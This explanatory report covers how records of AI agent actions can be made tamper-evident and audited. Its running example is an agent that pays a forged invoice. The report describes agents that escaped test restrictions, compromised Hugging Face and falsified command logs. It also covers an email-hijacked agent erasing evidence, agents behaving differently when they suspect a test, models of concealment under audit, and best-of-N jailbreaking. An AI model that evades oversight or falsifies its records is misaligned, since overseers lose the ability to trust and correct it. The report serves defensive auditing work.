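| "The old invoice has a different account" | A tool result containing the old invoice | The comparison had no visible basis |
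| "The user wants this paid without further checks" | The bookkeeper's own words | The model assumed a permission nobody gave |
| "The supplier has confirmed the change" | A reply from the supplier, or a note of a phone call | The model may have treated the forged email as its own confirmation |

A line that fails this test shows that the model's account is unreliable on at least one point, and may also show where the error began. The model could still have made up a passing line afterwards as a justification.

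A warning sign mentioned in the written reasoning is stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the reasoning contains "the account has changed, which could be fraud", the model had evidently detected the warning signs in some form, whatever else influenced the payment. If it doesn't mention the change, the investigator learns very little, because the model may have missed it, or the change may have affected the decision without appearing in the text. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about monitoring, which can catch some misbehaviour but isn't by itself strong evidence that a model is safe.

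The planted-hint experiments suggest a better way to investigate causes. An investigator who can rerun the task could do so against a simulated bank, 20 times with the bookkeeper's instruction as typed and 20 times without the words "don't bother checking". If the agent paid the fraudster 18 times with those words and 6 times without them, the words would clearly matter to this model's behavior, even if the original reasoning never mentioned them. The result wouldn't prove that the original payment depended on those words, since the agent sometimes paid without them.

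The simulation could also distort the result, because a model that treats the task as a possible test may be more careful with a simulated bank than it was with the real one. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks in a simulated setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

As long as nobody has altered the file, the client doesn't need most of this and can judge the bookkeeper's instruction without knowing why the model followed it.

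## How a local log can reveal tampering

The bookkeeper has had the laptop since the payment, and Claude Desktop's log is a plain text file. They could change "just pay it, don't bother checking" to "pay it once you've checked the details" in a few seconds with a text editor. A client who read the file a month later would see no sign of the edit.

Software can make a log tamper-evident, but it can't reliably stop people from editing files on computers they own. How well it reveals tampering depends on who changed the log and what else they could access.

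### Who might change the log

The bookkeeper is the obvious suspect because they have a motive and the password. They also had the laptop before the agent wrote its first log entry, which defeats one of the more sophisticated protections.

The agent could also alter its own log. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents that run on users' own machines and found that all four enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text. An attacker who hijacks such an agent through an email might therefore also get it to remove evidence of the attack from the log.

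Agents have already tried to falsify records. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) discusses an incident from July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents expected someone to check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, although OpenAI's grader did not check this. An independent investigation found that some of the agents developed techniques to make a record of computer commands show actions they had not taken.

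An intruder, such as the person who forged the supplier's email, may want to remove traces of the fraud. The log usually has entries before an intruder arrives, so there are existing records to protect.

The software maker writes the program that produces the log. If its agent made a payment without asking for the required approval, the maker might prefer a log that shows it asked. An update could make the program record approvals that nobody gave. Because the false entry would be the original, there would be no earlier version to compare it with.

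### Linking the entries

Suppose the log of the payment has five entries:

1. The bookkeeper's instruction.
2. The search result containing the forged email.
3. The request to pay €8,400 into the new account.
4. The bank's confirmation.
5. The agent's closing message.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the data gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

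In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The hash h(1) depends only on the instruction, while h(5) depends on all five entries and their order. To check the log, a reader recalculates the hashes and compares them with the stored ones.

If the bookkeeper edits only the instruction, the check fails at entry 1. It also fails if someone swaps two entries or removes one from the middle.

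However, the formula isn't secret, so the bookkeeper can edit the instruction and recalculate all five hashes to produce a chain as valid as the original. Deleting entries 4 and 5 is even easier, because the remaining three still form a valid chain. On its own, a hash chain catches only accidents and careless edits. But if somebody else copied h(5) before the edit, that 32-byte hash is enough to expose a change to any of the five entries.

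The software also has to hash exactly the same bytes for a given record every time. Two programs might store the payment as 8400 and 8400.0, or order its fields differently. The check would then fail although nobody had changed anything, and an honest bookkeeper could be accused of tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this with a strict encoding that allows only one way to write each record.

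### Adding a secret key

A keyed hash includes a secret key in the calculation, so only someone with the key can produce a valid hash for an altered entry. This stops an intruder who can write to the log but can't read the key from disguising a change. It also stops the bookkeeper, if the key is kept where the bookkeeper can't read it.

Anyone who can check a keyed hash can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. Digital signatures avoid this problem by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. The software can therefore give the client the public key without giving away the ability to forge signatures. The holder of the private key can still sign a false entry.

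The cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed the case where an intruder takes over the machine and finds the key. In their approach, the software uses each key for one entry, derives the next key from it and erases the old one:

K(i+1) = H(K(i))

Once the agent has logged the payment request as entry 3, the laptop holds only K(4). An intruder who breaks in then can calculate K(5) and all later keys, and forge everything from entry 4 onwards. But nobody can run the hash function backwards to recover K(3), so the intruder can't change the first three entries without detection. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity. Someone keeps K(1) off the laptop and can use it to check the whole log.

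This would help if the forged email hijacked the agent. If the software logs the email and erases that entry's key before the model reads the email, the agent can't later alter the entry without the change being detectable.

Evolving keys don't protect against the bookkeeper, who could copy K(1) before the software erases it and then recreate every later key. A backup containing K(1) would create the same risk. Evolving keys also don't fully protect the end of the log. An intruder who holds K(4) and cuts the log back to two entries can't write a convincing third, but if the log stops there, a checker may not know that it was longer.

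### Proving a single entry

With a hash chain, the client can't easily check the payment request alone. Even with a trusted copy of h(5), the client would also need to see every later entry, and in a long log those entries could concern other people.

A hash tree can reveal tampering with the log. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. If a level has an odd number of hashes, the software can pair the last one with a copy of itself.

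To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the bookkeeper supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entry 5. The client combines them in order and should arrive at the root. The three hashes are 32 bytes each, or 96 bytes in total, and doubling the length of the log adds only one more hash. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576.

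Later designs made trees more useful for growing logs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) credits Crosby and Wallach with efficient proofs of consistency as well as membership. A consistency proof lets a client with last week's root confirm that this week's log adds to the old one without rewriting it.

The tree can't reveal tampering if the only copy of its root is on the laptop, because the bookkeeper could edit the instruction and rebuild the tree as easily as the chain.

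### Lodging a copy of the hash elsewhere

An anchor is a copy of the log's latest hash, held by someone who cannot be made to alter it. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging tool for which an outside witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash.

Suppose the witness receives the entry count, 5, and the final hash, h(5), at 14:05 on the day of the payment. If the bookkeeper rewrites the instruction that evening, the new final hash won't match h(5). If the bookkeeper deletes the last two entries, the count will be wrong too. The witness never sees the emails or the instruction.

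A bookkeeper could do this manually by calculating the SHA-256 hash of each finished log and emailing the 64 characters to the client. They would have to do it routinely, because a hash sent after a dispute has started proves very little.

An anchor doesn't reveal changes made before it. If the bookkeeper edits the instruction at 14:00 and recalculates the chain, the 14:05 anchor protects the edited version. Anchoring more often leaves less time for such edits but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. They measured the size of the transactions and projected the fees, assuming one event per second.

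| Events per anchor | Longest gap | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Anchoring the log after a fixed number of events works poorly for a freelancer. The invoice job produced only five events, so if the log were anchored every 100, those entries might go unprotected for days. It would make more sense to anchor the log after the instruction and before any money moves, however few entries there are.

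The hash can also be anchored without a blockchain. A timestamping authority can sign it together with the time, or a transparency log can add it to a public list that only grows. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that these may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed in advance whom to trust, and they recommend a blockchain when the parties haven't. They did not test the alternatives side by side. The bookkeeper and the client already have a contract, so they could name a timestamping service in it.

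Anchors can also expose a fork, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then diverge. The bookkeeper might show one version to the client and another to an insurer. Both versions would pass a check of their own hashes, but only one can match the anchor.

If the bookkeeper deletes the session, an anchor still shows that a log existed, so the bookkeeper can't plausibly claim that the software never kept one. The anchor can't restore the deleted contents. The blockchain also records the time of each public anchor and the address that sent it, so anyone who connects the address with the bookkeeper can see roughly when the agent was working.

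### Restoring an old copy

Suppose the bookkeeper backs up the whole log folder on Monday, the agent pays the fraudster on Tuesday, and the bookkeeper restores Monday's copy on Wednesday. The restored files are genuine, so every hash matches, and even an evolving key will match Monday's last entry.

An anchor from Tuesday would expose the swap. A laptop without a connection could instead use a hardware counter, a number in a security chip that can only go up. Each time the software saves the log, it raises the counter and stores the new value with the log. The chip can also sign a statement of the current value. If the value stored with the restored log is 412 and the chip's counter is at 415, somebody has put back an old copy or deleted newer ones.

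The counter shows that saves are missing but not what they contained. Chips can also limit how often the counter changes, so software may raise it only once per session. The counter then misses a rollback within a session. It also cannot detect edits someone makes to an entry before the software saves it.

### Claude Desktop's log in a dispute

Claude Desktop uses one of these protections, the keyed hash. According to Anthropic, when the app has a signing key for a session, each log entry includes a keyed hash linked to the signed entries before it. The app keeps the key in a file beside the log. Without a key, the entries are unsigned. The app doesn't check the hashes, and they don't reveal whether entries were removed from the end of the log.

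The key's location matters most here, because the bookkeeper's account owns the folder. If the bookkeeper can also use the key, they could edit the log and then recalculate the hashes with a short script, which they could ask an agent to write.

An expert examining the log for the client might find any of the following:

| Finding | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every hash matches | Nobody changed the entries | The bookkeeper edited an entry and recalculated the hashes |
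| The hash of the instruction doesn't match | A fault damaged the file | Somebody edited the instruction and ignored the hashes |
| The log has no hashes and no key file | The app had no key for this session | Somebody removed both |
| Every hash matches, but the log ends early | The conversation ended there | Somebody deleted the later entries |

A failed hash check is the most informative result. It shows that the entry, its hash or the key has changed since the app wrote them, and where in the log the problem starts, but not who caused it. A match is much weaker evidence because it rules out careless edits but not skilled ones.

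Deleting the end of the log takes no skill. If the bookkeeper discovered the fraud that afternoon and typed, "I did think that account looked odd," deleting that message and everything after it would leave a log that passes the check without any recalculation.

The session's transcript, in the same directory, also holds the conversation. An examiner should compare it with the log, because someone in a hurry might edit one and forget the other. But the bookkeeper controls both, so a match is only weak evidence that neither was altered.

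Records from the bank and the mail service give better support, but they don't cover the instruction, which is the entry that matters most to the client. That entry has the least support because the model provider discarded its copy.

This also hurts an honest bookkeeper. If the log shows a sensible instruction, the client can point out that the bookkeeper had weeks to write one. An anchor from the day of the payment would answer most of that objection. Anthropic advises customers to keep an audit trail by exporting activity to their own collector, but a collector that the bookkeeper also runs would convince few people.

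### Measured against deliberate tampering

Agent Flight Recorder combines a chain, a tree and anchors. Its prototype intercepts each tool call and records the action the model proposed, any rule that software applied to it, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also records where the agent's information came from, which versions of the code were running and whether another agent had delegated the task.

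To test it, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten different positions, including the last two. They then counted how often each version of the recorder detected the change:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
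| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the final event. In this design, each event stores the hash of the one before it, so no event stores the hash of the last one.

The 90% figure still overstates the chain's protection, because it holds only if whoever tampers with the log leaves the later hashes alone. Recalculating them all would defeat an unkeyed chain at every position. The tree's 100% similarly requires the original hashes to be stored where the attacker can't rewrite them. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting whether a log was cut short after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

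The protection adds very little delay. The full version took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software had to prepare an anchor. A person waiting for a bank transfer would not notice these delays, so speed is a weak reason to leave the protections out.

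Structured records also made the log easier to search. In a simulated hijacking, the investigators wanted to know which safety rule had evaluated the destructive action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the right event.

The designers left out the model's reasoning because, they argue, its form varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and providers may forbid customers to log it. In the invoice case, their recorder could establish whether a person had approved the payment, but not whether the model had noticed the changed account number.

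NovaFabric packages the model calls, tool calls, file changes and approvals from a whole run. It signs the package, has an outside authority timestamp it and enters it in an append-only log. It can also remove passwords and other secrets and attach a signed statement of the removal. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tests, NovaFabric rejected all three kinds of tampering he tried. It also removed all 14 types of planted credential and left all nine harmless lookalikes in place.

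Seyedkazemi Ardebili says a reader has to trust, among other things, the software that captures events, the timestamping authority and, above all, whoever holds the signing key. The key holder can sign a false record that no later check will catch. NovaFabric has a version that runs entirely on one machine. If a freelancer used that version and kept the key, a valid signature would show only that the freelancer stood by the record, which the client already knew.

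A well-sealed record can still have gaps. In the tests, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and tool call, but its average completeness was 0.65 out of 1 when measured against all the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced. This is partly because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. It is also designed never to hold up the agent, so it drops or summarises events when its local buffer is full. A company may reasonably prefer that to having its logging software halt the business, but for payments it would be safer to make the agent wait.

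In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source agent-tracing products and found that none cryptographically protected its stored records against tampering.

### Proposals for a common standard

Investigators would have an easier job if every agent wrote its log in the same format. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts two drafts on the subject. Both are proposals by individuals and have not become standards.

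*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a record that includes the time, the agent, the action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record, with optional signatures and outside timestamps. Its most useful idea is that, in systems EU law classes as high-risk, software would have to write one record before it moves money and should write another afterwards. A record written only afterwards can't show that any check took place before the payment. The rule would be sensible for the bookkeeper's agent too, though that agent may well fall outside the high-risk category.

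The draft allows agents at the two lowest of its five trust levels to write their own records if they declare that they do so. At higher levels, a separate component such as a gateway should write the records and sign them with its own key. Sharif reasons that such a component "has no incentive to omit or alter records". That is true of the program, but whoever installed it may have plenty of incentive. If the gateway runs on the bookkeeper's laptop, the bookkeeper could still interfere with it, even though it is independent of the agent.

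For privacy, the records contain hashes of inputs, outputs and reasoning instead of the text. The log could be used to confirm that a copy of the instruction was genuine, but if the bookkeeper lost the text, nobody could recover it from the log. The client could test a suspicion by hashing "just pay it, don't bother checking", but the hash would match only if the wording and format were exact.

Sharif also provides for deletion, which European privacy law sometimes requires. The software replaces the deleted record with a marker that keeps the record's time and original hash and gives the reason for the deletion. The rest of the chain can still be checked. A bookkeeper could misuse this to destroy the instruction, but the marker would at least show that a record had been there and when it disappeared.

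*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a system in which the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records that share an identifier. For the invoice, the bookkeeper's side would record the instruction, the agent would record its actions, and the bank would record the transfer it received. An auditor could then compare the records, and someone who wanted to falsify the payment would have to change the bank's record as well.

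Under the draft, a separate auditing service would sign the records and register them in a transparency log, because an agent that records itself may produce useful data but can't give outsiders proof that is hard to deny. The service can run on the user's device, which would keep the records local. But that would also return control of the service to whoever keeps the records, unless the device could prove which software it was running. The draft's listed expiry date is 19 November 2026.

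### Valid hashes on a false or incomplete log

All these schemes protect the data the software gives them, whether or not it is accurate. If a bug makes the agent software treat a closed window as approval, the software will write "user approved payment" with a valid hash, signature and anchor. These prove that the software wrote the entry by a certain time, but the client can't tell from them whether the bookkeeper approved the payment.

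An intruder with full control of the machine can do the same thing on purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues, like Schneier and Kelsey before them, promise protection only for entries written before the break-in. A reader may not know when that was, so it is hard to tell which entries to trust.

Showing that a log is complete is even harder. If entries are numbered, an auditor can tell that someone has removed entry 3, but not that an event never reached the recorder. The bookkeeper might make a payment through the bank's own app, or give the awkward instruction to a different agent that keeps no log. The original agent's log would still be valid, but it would contain no record of either.

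A large part of an agent's logs can be missing, as in the Hugging Face intrusion. Brian Kuan, who wrote the logging tool that Zorz describes, cites Hugging Face's account, which says that the agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days and that investigators could retrieve only some of its logs. A hash chain would have helped them trust the logs they had, but not find out what else the agent did.

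Developers can make it harder to leave tool calls out of the log by requiring every call to pass through a gateway that records it. Remote attestation could show that the gateway was running unmodified software. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this as future work and accept that some routes around the gateway would remain.

The easiest way to test whether a log is complete is to compare it with someone else's records. If the bank shows three payments made with the agent's access and the log shows two, the log is missing a payment, even if all the hashes are valid. This works only for actions that an outside party records, which excludes what the user typed to the agent.

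### When more audits produce better concealment

If tampering is possible, the client might want to inspect the logs more often. Gans and Holden analyse how more frequent inspection affects the behaviour of whoever is being watched. Their model is theoretical, so its results depend on assumptions about how agents weigh gains against penalties, and it doesn't measure how often real agents respond as it predicts.

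In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and a violation. If it chooses the violation, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it. More frequent audits make violations less attractive, but any agent that still commits a violation has more reason to hide it.

The two effects can diverge, as in this example with invented numbers. An agent loses 100 points if it is caught in a violation and 5 points whenever it hides one. An audit catches 90% of open violations and 20% of hidden ones.

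With audits of 5% of jobs, an agent expects to lose 0.05 × 0.9 × 100, or 4.5 points, for an open violation. For a hidden one it expects to lose 6 points, 1 in penalties and 5 from the hiding itself, so it doesn't hide. With audits of 20% of jobs, it expects to lose 18 points for an open violation and 9 for a hidden one. An agent that stands to gain 7 points from a violation would therefore commit it at the 5% audit rate but not at 20%. An agent that stands to gain 12 points would commit it at either rate, but would hide it at 20%. Its chance of getting caught therefore falls from 4.5% to 4%, although there are four times as many audits.

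An auditor who looked only at the number of violations found could easily misread a drop. Agents might be behaving better, hiding violations better, or both.

The model also gives three conditions under which rare, random audits deter every kind of agent. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must be unable to find out in advance which jobs the auditor will examine, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. A model provider can meet the last condition more easily than an employer can with staff, because the provider writes the agent's training objective.

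If an agent can erase the evidence with less effort than the violation is worth to it, no penalty or frequency of audits will deter every agent. In the example, suppose that 5 points of effort reduce the chance of detection to zero. The agent with 12 points to gain then nets 7, whatever the penalty. Gans and Holden conclude that deterrence then requires better evidence, harder concealment or a smaller gain from breaking the rules, for instance by giving the agent credit for stopping when it can't do the job properly.

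They note that the same mechanisms apply to people, and a local log can come close to the erasable case. The bookkeeper can easily delete a session in Claude Desktop and say it was to free disk space. If the client announced monthly inspections and changed nothing else, the bookkeeper might give fewer careless instructions but delete more of those that remained. Anchoring every session would make the deletions visible. Every session has to be anchored because anchoring only those picked for inspection would reveal the choice to anyone watching the laptop's connections.

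Another theoretical model, in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), also predicts that the more credible the check on where an agent's evidence came from, the stronger the agent's incentive to tamper with it. The paper does not treat this as a reason to stop auditing. Announcing that nobody will detect cheating would remove the incentive, but the paper argues that the people running a test would then no longer know whether the agents had cheated.

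In the July incident, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden attribute the failure to choices OpenAI had made. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could only take away their credit for the task, so an agent that expected to earn no credit by stopping had nothing to lose by cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

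## How employers and model providers monitor agents whose records they do not hold

If the bookkeeper worked for an accounting firm instead of freelancing, the firm would choose the agent, pay for it and manage the laptop. It could arrange for a second copy of the record before anything went wrong, which a freelancer's client usually can't do. The model provider is also well placed to monitor the agent, because every request to a remote model passes through its servers. How much either can see depends on settings and contracts, many of which changed during 2026.

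### The gap in Cowork's records

In March 2026, employers could inspect little of what their staff did in Cowork, Claude Desktop's mode for longer tasks. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that the app stored conversation history on staff computers, where administrators could neither manage it centrally nor export it. Cowork activity was also missing from Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and Compliance API, which lets an employer's software retrieve staff conversations with Claude. Anthropic told companies that needed an audit trail for compliance not to use Cowork for regulated work. An owner could switch Cowork off only for the whole organisation.

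Anthropic closed most of this gap in August 2026. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta feature for Enterprise customers that stores a transcript of each session on Anthropic's servers, with the user's verified ID and email address.

Anthropic now records the requests that the app was already sending to the model and rebuilds the transcript from them, according to its *Retrieve session transcripts*. It didn't have to install anything on the laptops to do this. Employers could previously get the history only from the laptops, although the data needed to rebuild it was already leaving them.

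For the payment, the transcript would show the bookkeeper's instruction, the text of the forged email and the request to pay €8,400. By default, the transcript cuts each tool input and each piece of a tool's output at 10,000 bytes, so the end of a long email could be missing unless the firm asked for more. It contains no reasoning, reasoning summaries or system prompt. If the agent had received the invoice as a PDF, the firm would see a placeholder instead of the file. Passwords and personal data appear unmasked.

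The server copy is much harder to tamper with than the one on the laptop. How long it lasts depends on the firm's retention period, so deleting the session from the laptop shouldn't remove it. If someone altered the model's earlier messages on the laptop and then continued the session, Anthropic would try to match those messages with the responses it had captured and would label any it couldn't match as unverified.

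However, Anthropic records these sessions only after the employer enables the Compliance API, and only while staff are signed in with their Enterprise accounts. The firm can't retrieve sessions that employees run from personal accounts. The transcripts also exclude Claude Code sessions that run through another company's cloud platform and any session under zero data retention. They don't show anything the agent did on the laptop that never reached Anthropic, such as changes to a file whose contents the agent didn't send.

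When a transcript is missing, the interface gives the same error whether the session never existed, belonged to an organisation outside the firm's access, ran under zero data retention or has expired. A compliance officer therefore cannot conclude from the error that the bookkeeper never ran the session. Even a message marked "not captured" may exist, because Anthropic uses that label for content its own policies withhold.

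### Sending events to the employer's own collector

A firm that would rather not leave six years of transcripts with Anthropic can instead have Cowork send a stream of events to a collector the firm runs. Cowork does this using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what software is doing. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that Cowork sends no events until an administrator supplies the collector's address.

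Each prompt, tool call, model request and permission decision produces an event. Events from the same prompt share an identifier, so the firm could pick out everything the agent did after the bookkeeper asked it to pay the invoice. The permission events show whether the user approved an action, rejected it or had already allowed the agent to take it without asking. The transcript on Anthropic's servers contains only messages and tool activity, so the events are better evidence of whether the user authorized an action.

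Current versions of the app send only metadata by default. The employer has to turn on content capture on each device to get the text of prompts and responses. Some older versions send text unless the employer has turned it off, so a firm that believes it collects only metadata should check which versions its staff are running. The events the app sends always include the paths of connected folders and, on standard deployments, the user's email address. A folder name such as "Redundancies 2027" can reveal sensitive information even without any prompt text.

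The table compares the two sources for an ordinary Enterprise deployment:

| What the firm wants | Transcript held by Anthropic | Events sent to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's instruction | Full text | Text only with content capture |
| The forged email | Text, cut short by default | The result's size and whether the tool succeeded |
| The payment request | Details, cut short by default | Details only with content capture |
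| Who approved the payment | No separate approval record | Approved, rejected or automatic |
| How long the record lasts | Six years by default | As long as the firm chooses |

The version of the app that organisations connect to their own model provider can export more. According to Anthropic, one setting captures tool results and another captures the full requests to the model and its responses. The full requests should include the system prompt, which the log on the laptop may lack.

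The app normally sends events over the user's own network connection. Someone who controls the device could presumably block them, although an employer might notice that they had stopped. The events carry sequence numbers, so a jump from 14 to 17 would suggest that two are missing. But Anthropic says the numbering starts again when a stopped session resumes, so this check works only within an uninterrupted stretch of a session.

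Neither method can recover activity from before recording began, so Anthropic's course for administrators advises employers to set up recording before staff get access. The course also says that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control", and many corporate logs go unreviewed.

### Deletion and legal holds

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter in a lawsuit or an investigation. Employers need to know which settings delete agent records, because some delete them without notice.

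Suppose the firm keeps conversations for 30 days, the shortest period it can set. The agent pays the fraudster on 10 February, and the client's lawyer writes to complain on 1 March. The firm has until about 12 March to copy the transcript from Anthropic's servers. Lengthening the retention period on 1 March wouldn't extend that deadline, because Anthropic stores each message for the period in force when it captured the message. A firm with a longer period that shortened it would immediately lose access to older messages. The course for administrators describes a fictional company that copies whatever it must keep into its own archive before the retention period ends, which seems the safest arrangement.

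The retention setting applies to the whole organisation, so if one regulated team needs a short retention period, every team gets it, including those whose work is more likely to end in a dispute. A firm that encrypts its transcripts with its own key can also make them unreadable by disabling the key, so a legal hold has to cover keys as well as transcripts.

On laptops connected to another provider, employers can have idle chats and Cowork tasks deleted automatically after 1 to 3,650 days. Users get no notice, and pinning a session doesn't protect it. Anthropic also warns that newer versions apply the rule more strictly than older ones, so the app may delete many old sessions at once soon after an update. This could destroy evidence that no one meant to delete.

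Turning off automatic deletion is not enough for a legal hold, because the bookkeeper can still delete the session by hand. The firm should also copy the files, preferably before telling the bookkeeper why it wants them.

### What an employer may read

Being able to collect a record doesn't give an employer the right to read it. The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in September 2017.

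Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for several days, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts sided with the company. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that those courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

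The judgment doesn't forbid monitoring. It gives national courts a set of questions to ask about it:

- Did the employer tell staff clearly, and in advance, that it might monitor them and how?
- How far did the monitoring go, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
- What reason did the employer have, and was it strong enough to justify reading content as well as tracking the flow of messages?
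- Could a less intrusive method have worked?
- What happened to the employee as a result, and did the results serve the stated purpose?
- What safeguards did the employee have, especially against the employer reading content without prior notice?

The Romanian courts had not established whether Bărbulescu knew beforehand that his employer might read the contents of his messages, and a general ban on personal use was not enough to show that he did.

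These questions apply well to agent records. Exporting only metadata is roughly like tracking the flow of messages, and capturing content is like reading them. An accounting firm could probably justify recording every payment approval, but it would have more trouble justifying keeping the full text of everything its staff typed for six years because that was the default setting, particularly as people ask agents about their health and their marriages. If a payment were disputed, the firm could more easily defend reading the session concerned than searching all of them.

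American law gives employers more freedom to monitor staff. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages but allows it where one party consents, and employers commonly get that consent through a policy that staff sign. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania held that an employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages sent over the company's email system, even if, as he alleged, managers had promised not to use such messages to dismiss people. That is an old decision by a single trial court, but the Strasbourg court seems very unlikely to treat a broken promise so lightly.

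Some US states require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. Since 2022, New York has required private employers to tell new staff about it in writing and get their acknowledgment, which a firm could do with a form on the first day. A firm in Bucharest would also have to show that what it collected was proportionate.

### Why providers want to see more than one request

Model providers want to know whether a customer, or somebody using a customer's stolen password, is using the model for a serious crime. Lately they also want to know whether the model itself is doing something nobody asked for. They mostly don't care whether an individual bookkeeper was careless.

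Under traditional zero data retention, automated filters can check each request only as it arrives. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack this can miss. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through.

An attacker who tries enough variations of a prompt will probably succeed, even if each one is unlikely to work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A filter that checks each attempt separately finds only a slightly odd prompt each time, but one that checks all 300 together is very unlikely to miss the attack.

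Other attacks are even harder to notice in a single request. A hacker can ask one session to map a network, another to explain a software flaw and a third to write a script, and each request may look like ordinary research. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. The attacker's agent handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

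OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the risk that an agent, with no criminal involved, keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. The request that contains the forbidden action may look harmless to anyone who can't see the earlier order.

The argument is right that some misuse is visible only across requests, but it doesn't establish how much, and the companies' announcements include no figures. It also doesn't establish that the provider must store the data, which became the main point of dispute.

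### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all prompts and outputs for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Organisations with zero data retention had to give it up in any workspace where they wanted to use these models. Nothing changed for consumers because Anthropic already retained their conversations.

Automated systems analyse the data Anthropic retains. By default, no Anthropic employee can read this data, but if the systems flag a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may read it. Anthropic logs each time a reviewer does so, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

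The rule also applied to customers who reached the models through cloud companies, including some who had chosen that route to avoid such rules. InfoQ (2026) reported on teams that used Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, and wanted their data to stay there. Soon after the dispute began, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access to both models, citing a US export control directive. Some teams had already turned on data sharing for a whole account and had to turn it off. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock.

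AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now describes an arrangement that addresses part of the objection. AWS stores the Fable traffic itself, may have its own staff review what the filters flag, and doesn't share the retained data with Anthropic. That might satisfy a customer who distrusts Anthropic but trusts Amazon. But a bank whose rules restrict who may see client information could still have an outsider reading it.

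### OpenAI's answer

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while keeping zero data retention. OpenAI said in its announcement that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let a provider keep sensitive content, but it did not name the provider. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) named Anthropic.

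Under the scheme, the customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems scan the accumulated requests. If they find a problem, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI staff see no content unless the customer chooses to share some, for instance in an appeal. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

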